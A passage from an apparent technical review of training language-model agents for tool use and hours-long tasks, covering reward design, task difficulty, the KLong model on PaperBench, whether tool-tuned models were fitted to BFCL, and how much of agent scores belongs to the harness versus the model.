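| SFT, then RL moving from partial credit to complete success | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a reward for complete success alone came within about three points of the best alternative at every model size. This supports a milder claim than their conclusion that such a reward is insufficient. RL made far more difference than the choice of reward, adding 43 points to the 7B model's score with partial credit. Partial credit doesn't solve credit assignment, since it grades the finished plan and gives every step the same share. With about nine calls per task, training may work without identifying which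 step mattered.

The difficulty of the training tasks had a larger effect. The 3B model reached 45.3% after training only on easy requests, 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones, and 25.9% after training only on hard ones, where successes were too rare to learn from. Doubling the number of requests from 1,000 to 2,000 added only 0.9 points.

More elaborate training algorithms helped only the smallest model. ARPO is similar to entropy-guided branching but works during training, starting extra attempts from steps where the model is uncertain. It raised the 1.5B model's score from 30.1% to 37.5%, but the 7B model scored higher with ordinary GRPO (62.8%) than with ARPO (58.3%). GRPO also used a third less computing time.

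Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random during training. The 3B model coped with a failure rate of 5% but learned noticeably less at 10%. They then tested it with tools that always worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with faulty tools prepares a model for tool failures. Lv and colleagues found that such training does prepare a model if the examples also show the right response to a failure.

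These models were trained on one kind of task, so their scores are weak evidence of general planning ability. After training with the partial-credit reward, the 7B model was worse at answering questions with a search engine than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

### Tasks that last for hours

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained *KLong*, a model with 106 billion parameters, to do tasks much longer than nine calls. It learned mainly to reproduce the results of machine learning papers, which can take an agent twelve hours and hundreds of turns. A single attempt is too long for the model's context, so they had to change both stages of training.

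For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 are cut into overlapping pieces. Each piece begins with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, then continues with later work. If the context had room for 200 turns, one piece might cover turns 1 to 200 and the next turns 151 to 350. The model therefore always trains with the original task in its context.

Reinforcement learning then began with a two-hour limit per attempt, which rose to four hours and then six. The scores below are from PaperBench, where a language model grades the reproduced code for 20 papers against a detailed checklist.

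| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| General SFT | 38.63 |
| SFT on split trajectories | 55.92 |
| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.59 |

The split trajectories brought the largest gain, but they also taught the model to work for longer. Its average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and from an hour and a half to almost nine hours. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working longer rather than from making better use of earlier facts. The ablation doesn't include a run with a six-hour limit from the start, which would show whether raising the limit gradually is better than just doing more RL.

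RL added less on other benchmarks, so persistence on research papers evidently carries over only in part. KLong repaired 314 of 500 software faults on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 304 before RL, and solved eight of 48 hard terminal tasks instead of seven. MLE-bench consists of past Kaggle contests, which Chen and colleagues gave as their example of a long task. There, KLong beat the median human entry in six of 22 contests, up from five, and won one gold medal.

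### Fine-tuning and the multi-turn score

Training can also raise scores on the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used to diagnose long tasks. Their results include two models with extra training for tool use, ToolACE-2 and watt-tool-70B. The table lists each in a row below the general model it came from. It also gives parameter F1 on Seal-Tools, a different benchmark, as a check.

| Model | BFCL, multi-turn | Seal-Tools, parameter F1 |
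|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.88% | 79.6% |
| ToolACE-2 | 37.12% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 13.25% | 86.7% |
| watt-tool-70B | 55.88% | 0.2% |

The trained 8B model does almost three times as well as a 70B model without that training, so small models need not score low on multi-turn tasks. ToolACE-2 improved without the human-written hints that had corrected about half of Llama's failures.

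It is harder to tell whether the developers aimed their training at BFCL. ToolACE-2 also improved on Seal-Tools, so some of what it learned isn't specific to BFCL. However, it became worse at TaskBench, which requires a plan of connected tool calls. Its average F1 for the connections between tools was 16%, compared with 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Watt-tool-70B's results are more suspicious. The extra training probably caused its format failures on Seal-Tools, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives validly formatted answers to over 99% of the requests there. Watt-tool-70B also picks the right tool on only 10% of RoTBench's clean tasks, down from 63% before that training. Either training aimed at BFCL or training on any data with a single call format would explain these results. A fairer test of its skill would keep BFCL's format and replace the simulated systems with new ones.

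### How much belongs to the harness?

A study has to change either the model or the harness and keep the other fixed to separate their effects. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did this. The table shows scores from *OneDayAgent* as percentages.

| Kept fixed | Changed | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| OneDayAgent | Five models | 61% to 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | Subtasks and final check in OneDayAgent | 77% to 82% |
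| Terminus 2 | Seven models | 18% to 64% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Seven harnesses | 25% to 34% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Seven harnesses | 7% to 20% |

In both studies, changing the model made more difference than changing the harness, but these ranges depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The seven models run from GPT-5.4-nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.7, whereas all seven harnesses were serious attempts to do the job well. A company that already uses the best available model can't gain another 46 points by switching models, but it can still improve its harness.

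We also cannot divide a score into fixed shares for the model and the harness, because the effect of each depends on the other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B leads GLM-4.7-Flash by 11 points with the Terminus 2 harness and by 20 points with Terminus-KIRA. A leaderboard that lists only the models could therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

Training also changes how much a harness helps. On BrowseComp-Plus, context folding scored six points lower than keeping a long, complete history before RL, and three points higher afterwards. With 150 questions, neither gap is conclusive, but a developer who tried folding only on the untrained model would probably have rejected it.
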